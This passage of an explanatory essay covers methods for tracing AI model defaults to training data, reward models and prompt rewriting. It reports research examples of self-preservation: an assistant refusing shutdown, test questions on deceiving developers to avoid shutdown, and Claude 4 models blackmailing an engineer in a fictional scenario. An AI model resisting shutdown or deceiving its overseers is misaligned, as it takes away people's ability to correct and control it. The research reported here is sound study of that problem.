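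This affects the remedy, though it doesn't help a user who asks for an engineer and gets a man nine times out of ten. Adding more pictures captioned "female engineer" might do little for prompts that just say "engineer". Removing "female" from existing captions could work better, and Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people use.

The same problem arises with stories. Most fiction in a training set comes with a title, a genre or a previous chapter, but a request such as "write a story" provides none of these. It would be fairest to compare the model's stories with training stories that follow an equally bare request, and most of those are probably in the post-training data.

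### Finding the documents behind an output

Data attribution tries to identify the particular documents that led to an output. The simplest tools look for wording that the output shares with the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares an OLMo model's answer with all of its training data in under five seconds. That data is about 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data. The system finds the longest passages in the answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps those made up of the rarest words, and shows up to ten documents for each.

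In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien containing the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", and OLMoTrace found the phrase in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The model may have learned it there or from any of the other texts that quote it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes.

Exact matching also misses anything the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than about 15 tokens, OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first, because each new name broke up the match. Events are even harder to find this way, because two stories in which the patient gets good news may not share a single phrase.

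Influence functions don't depend on shared wording. They estimate how much more likely an output y would become if a document d had slightly more weight in training:

influence of d on y ≈ g(y)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ g(d).

Here g(y) is the gradient of the log probability of y, which is the direction to move the model's parameters to make y more likely. Similarly, g(d) is the direction in which training on d moves them. The matrix G adjusts for some parameters affecting the model's predictions more than others, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. If we ignore the adjustment and suppose a model has only two parameters, a document with gradient (1, 1) has an influence of 3 on an output with gradient (2, 1), and a document with gradient (1, −2) has none.

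Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one example, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses and says it enjoys living and learning.

For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the model's answer but were mostly unrelated to it, including one about bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the most influential passages were mostly science fiction in which an AI behaves like a living thing and often wants to survive. The top passage was a scene in which the spaceship computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay. But the second was about a man dying of thirst in a desert, so the model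 may have drawn on stories about human survival too.

Grosse and colleagues concluded that the assistant was probably imitating characters of this kind in a general way, because they found no nearly identical sentences in the data. This is a plausible reading of the passages, but the method has several limits:

- The answer came from a fine-tuned assistant, but they calculated the influences for a model that had only been through pretraining.
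- They could search only a fraction of the pretraining data.
- The influence was spread over a great many passages, so removing the scene with Hal would probably have changed very little.
- When they reversed the order of the key phrases in a passage, its influence often fell almost to zero, so the method may overlook relevant documents.

Different attribution methods can also identify different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one kind of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could choose the method whose results suit them. Researchers can guard against this by naming their method in advance and also reporting results from at least one other method.

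### Comparing a model before and after each stage

In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3 7B after each of four training stages. They gave each version 4,442 requests of the form "Choose a random popular butterfly", repeating each request 30 times. The model gave the same answer at least 20 times for 17.8% of the requests after pretraining, 35.8% after supervised tuning, 46.2% after preference tuning and 51.5% after reinforcement learning.

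Vo and colleagues also put each question into 30 everyday situations, for example by asking which butterfly should go on the front of a birthday invitation. After supervised tuning, the model chose the monarch every time when asked directly and in 93% of the situations. It chose 42 as a random number 73% of the time when asked directly, but in only 13% of the situations. They call the preference for the monarch a deep bias and the preference for 42 a shallow one.

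Between pretraining and the final model, deep biases rose only from 9.8% to 12.6% of requests, while shallow ones rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. So post-training mostly added biases that depend on the wording of the request. A researcher who tests a finished model with a single wording could easily wrongly attribute one of these to pretraining.

A similar number of deep biases before and after the later training stages doesn't show that pretraining fixed them, because the favourite answers can change. Even among the deepest biases after supervised tuning, the favourite answer differed from the pretrained model's in 38% of cases. The format may account for some of these differences, since the pretrained model can't use a chat format and received each request as a question with a space for the answer.

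Vo and colleagues then searched the supervised tuning data for short answers that could explain the 1,590 biases they had found at that stage, but found a specific example for only a small fraction. Most of the biases must have come from many examples together, or from earlier training.

Different defaults arise at different stages of training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct developed a bias towards harmless options during preference tuning, with little sign of it before. The related Think model also went through preference tuning but never developed the bias. The Think model's preference data compares stronger and weaker reasoning, while the Instruct model's compares answers to users. This suggests that the content of the preference data caused the bias, though the two models also had different supervised tuning.

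A default can also have causes in two stages of training. Pretraining might make a model slightly more likely to choose a monarch than other butterflies, and preference tuning might then amplify that lead. The default would seem to originate in preference tuning, even though pretraining is why the model favours a monarch rather than a red admiral.

### Changing the data and training again

The most direct test is to change the training data and see whether the default changes. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) did this to find out whether text about AI gives models a script for their own conduct. The AI is one of the roles in that script, and the event left open is what it does when, for example, somebody wants to replace it.

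In one study, researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from text with documents about AI removed, using a word list that flagged about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents in which AIs faced difficult choices and behaved either badly or well. These documents included research papers, news articles, science fiction and film plots.

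The models then answered 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered an AI assistant two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers to avoid being shut down. The researchers had based the artificial documents on some of the questions and held out the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
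|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding the documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, including on questions the documents didn't cover. This is strong evidence that pretraining text about AI can change how a model predicts an AI will behave.

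The evidence that existing stories make models behave badly is weaker. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the ordinary model's rate of 45% doesn't show that it had learned to expect bad behaviour. The drop to 31% after filtering does suggest that the existing text mattered. But the filter removed technical and factual writing as well as fiction, so we can't tell how much of the drop was due to stories. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind because of the cost.

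The differences partly survived post-training. After all four models had the same supervised and preference tuning and were told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs now also did better than the ordinary one, so removing every story about a dangerous AI may not be the best remedy. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may more easily correct behaviour that the model has already learned well.

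Anthropic tested a similar idea on its own models. In earlier experiments, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they now think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do, because its safety training had hardly covered such situations. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

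A model behaved better in the tests after further training on invented stories about AIs that behave well, none of them written to be about blackmail. A larger collection, which combined such stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, so that drop can't be credited to the stories alone.

These results fit well with Grosse and colleagues' work, which traced the refusal to be shut down to science fiction. However, correcting a behaviour with good stories doesn't prove that bad stories caused it. To test the cause, researchers would need to remove only the fiction about AI from the training data.

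Such tests don't always require training a model from scratch. When Tice and colleagues added the good documents only in the last 1% of the base model's training, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout. Someone tracing the source of the lighthouse stories could therefore start with a base model and change only the training that follows.

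### Reward models that change who appears

A search of a model's pretraining data would miss defaults that come from a reward model, a separate model that scores outputs during post-training. Developers usually train it on preference data to give high scores to outputs people would like. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) studied how reward models affect who performs an action in a video.

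Their prompts covered 42 actions, such as baking, fishing and praying. A typical prompt described an East Asian person baking cookies in a cosy kitchen, without mentioning gender. They tuned the same video model with several reward models and compared the results. Their score is the male share minus the female share, the same gap that Masoudian and colleagues measured in stories. A score of 0 means equal numbers and 1 means only men. The table converts the scores into percentages. It also shows each reward model's own preference, measured on pictures of men and women doing the same things, where a positive number means a preference for men.

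| Reward model used for tuning | Its preference | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Trained to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Trained to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the reward model caused the change. Cai and colleagues built both reward models from the same pairs of pictures, reversing only which gender was marked as better. When they tuned the same video model with each one, the share of men went up with one and down with the other.

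The size of the change is harder to explain. HPSv2.1 only slightly preferred women, but it lowered the share of men more than the reward model that strongly preferred women. Cai and colleagues chose not to train a neutral reward model because they expected it to reinforce the existing imbalance. That seems doubtful, since HPSv2.1 and PickScore were both fairly close to neutral and reduced the imbalance considerably. A neutral reward model would have been a useful comparison.

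The reward models HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore all started from CLIP, which was close to neutral at −0.07. Training on a public set of human preferences moved HPSv2.0 to +0.60. In that set, people more often preferred the picture of a man for 18 of the 26 actions with enough data. In PickScore's training data, people more often preferred the picture of a woman for 11 of 18 actions, but if there were no real preference, a split at least that far in women's favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. HPSv2.1 changed the most, but its developers haven't released its training data, so outsiders can't check it.

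Preference data may not be the whole explanation either. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared text reward models trained on the same preference data but built from different language models, Gemma and Llama. The Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models gave different scores to words for agency and communion. More preference data narrowed the gap, but some other reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 preferences. A chatbot's default could therefore come from the pretraining data of a different model, the one its developers used to build the reward model.

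### Prompts that the product rewrites

Some image generators rewrite a request before drawing it, so an unusual detail may come from the rewritten prompt rather than the image model. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examined this rewriting in three commercial systems: OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5, and Google's Imagen 4.

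WORLDVIEW is a collection of 8,960 prompts built from 280 short English descriptions of everyday scenes, such as "a living room". Each description was combined with a place and translated into a language spoken there, for example to ask in Italian for a living room in Italy. The collection covers 31 combinations of place and language, with 15 languages in all.

To measure how much the place changed the rewritten prompt, they converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, e, and calculated

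1 − cos(e(no place), e(place)).

A value of 0 means the two have the same meaning by this measure. The average was lowest for the United States in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, and reached 0.47 for Finland when the requests were in Finnish. The systems apparently treat an unspecified living room as close to an American one. Language may explain some of the difference, because the American requests and the requests without a place were both in English.

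A large difference isn't necessarily bad, since a Finnish living room should look Finnish. The words the systems added are more revealing. For Finland they included "snow" and "birch", even when the request was about advertising or politics. The systems added pyramids and sphinxes for Egypt, and sombreros and cacti for Mexico. For the Swiss and Nordic places with the narrowest vocabularies, at least one of the ten most distinctive words appeared in 77% to 96% of the rewritten prompts.

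Urman and colleagues then tested whether the rewriting changed the pictures. They gave the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten versions to two image models that don't rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2. They used only English prompts, for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. Kangaroos became distinctive of the Australian pictures, and pubs of the British ones, only when the models received the rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception, because the image models added details such as bindis and curry even without rewriting.

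Each pair of pictures came from the same model with the same settings, so the change in the prompt must have caused the difference. The test doesn't show whether the problem is rewriting in general or the particular details that GPT-Image chose. A third set of prompts, with just as much added detail but no national symbols, would distinguish these explanations. Rewriting also isn't the only source of these details, since only 33% to 46% of the distinctive things in the commercial systems' pictures were already distinctive in the rewritten prompts.

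Google's Gemini was an earlier example of a default from the product layer. In February 2024, Google paused the chatbot's pictures of people after users asked for German soldiers from 1943 and got some Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms. Google said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense. Users also reported finding hidden instructions to add different genders and ethnicities to requests that didn't specify them. A rule meant to fill in unspecified details had overridden details that the requests implied, and searching the training data for pictures of such soldiers would not have revealed this.

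### What outsiders can check

Few models allow all of these tests. The OLMo models come closest, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes their pretraining data, their post-training data and versions from each stage. Much of the evidence therefore comes from OLMo, although its defaults may differ from those of the chatbots that most people use. Tice and colleagues have also released their models and data. The pretraining data for early versions of Stable Diffusion is public, except for the data used to train CLIP. Anyone can download the finished Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, but not their full training data. Outsiders can't download the leading commercial models or see their training data.

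Two laws now require companies to disclose information about their training data. One is the European Union's AI Act, under which providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for the summary covers pretraining and post-training. In it, providers name large public datasets and the web domains from which they took the most text or pictures, and describe licensed data, user data and synthetic data (data generated by AI) in general terms. They can give the amounts in broad ranges. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market before August 2025.

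California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since 2022. Developers must post on their websites a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, the types of data, the approximate number of data points, when they collected the data, and whether they used synthetic data.

With these summaries, an outsider can learn whether a company used a particular public dataset and then search that dataset for lighthouses or male doctors. The search gives only a count, which is the weakest evidence in the table, and it covers only part of the training data. The summaries don't show how often the company repeated each dataset in training, and they don't contain the preference pairs themselves. Neither law's summary requirement makes a company release earlier versions of its model so that outsiders can compare training stages.

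The summaries don't cover prompt rewriting either. When Urman and colleagues collected their data, OpenAI and Google still returned the rewritten prompts through their APIs, but not on their websites. The researchers had planned to include xAI's image generator too, but xAI had withdrawn access to its rewritten prompts.
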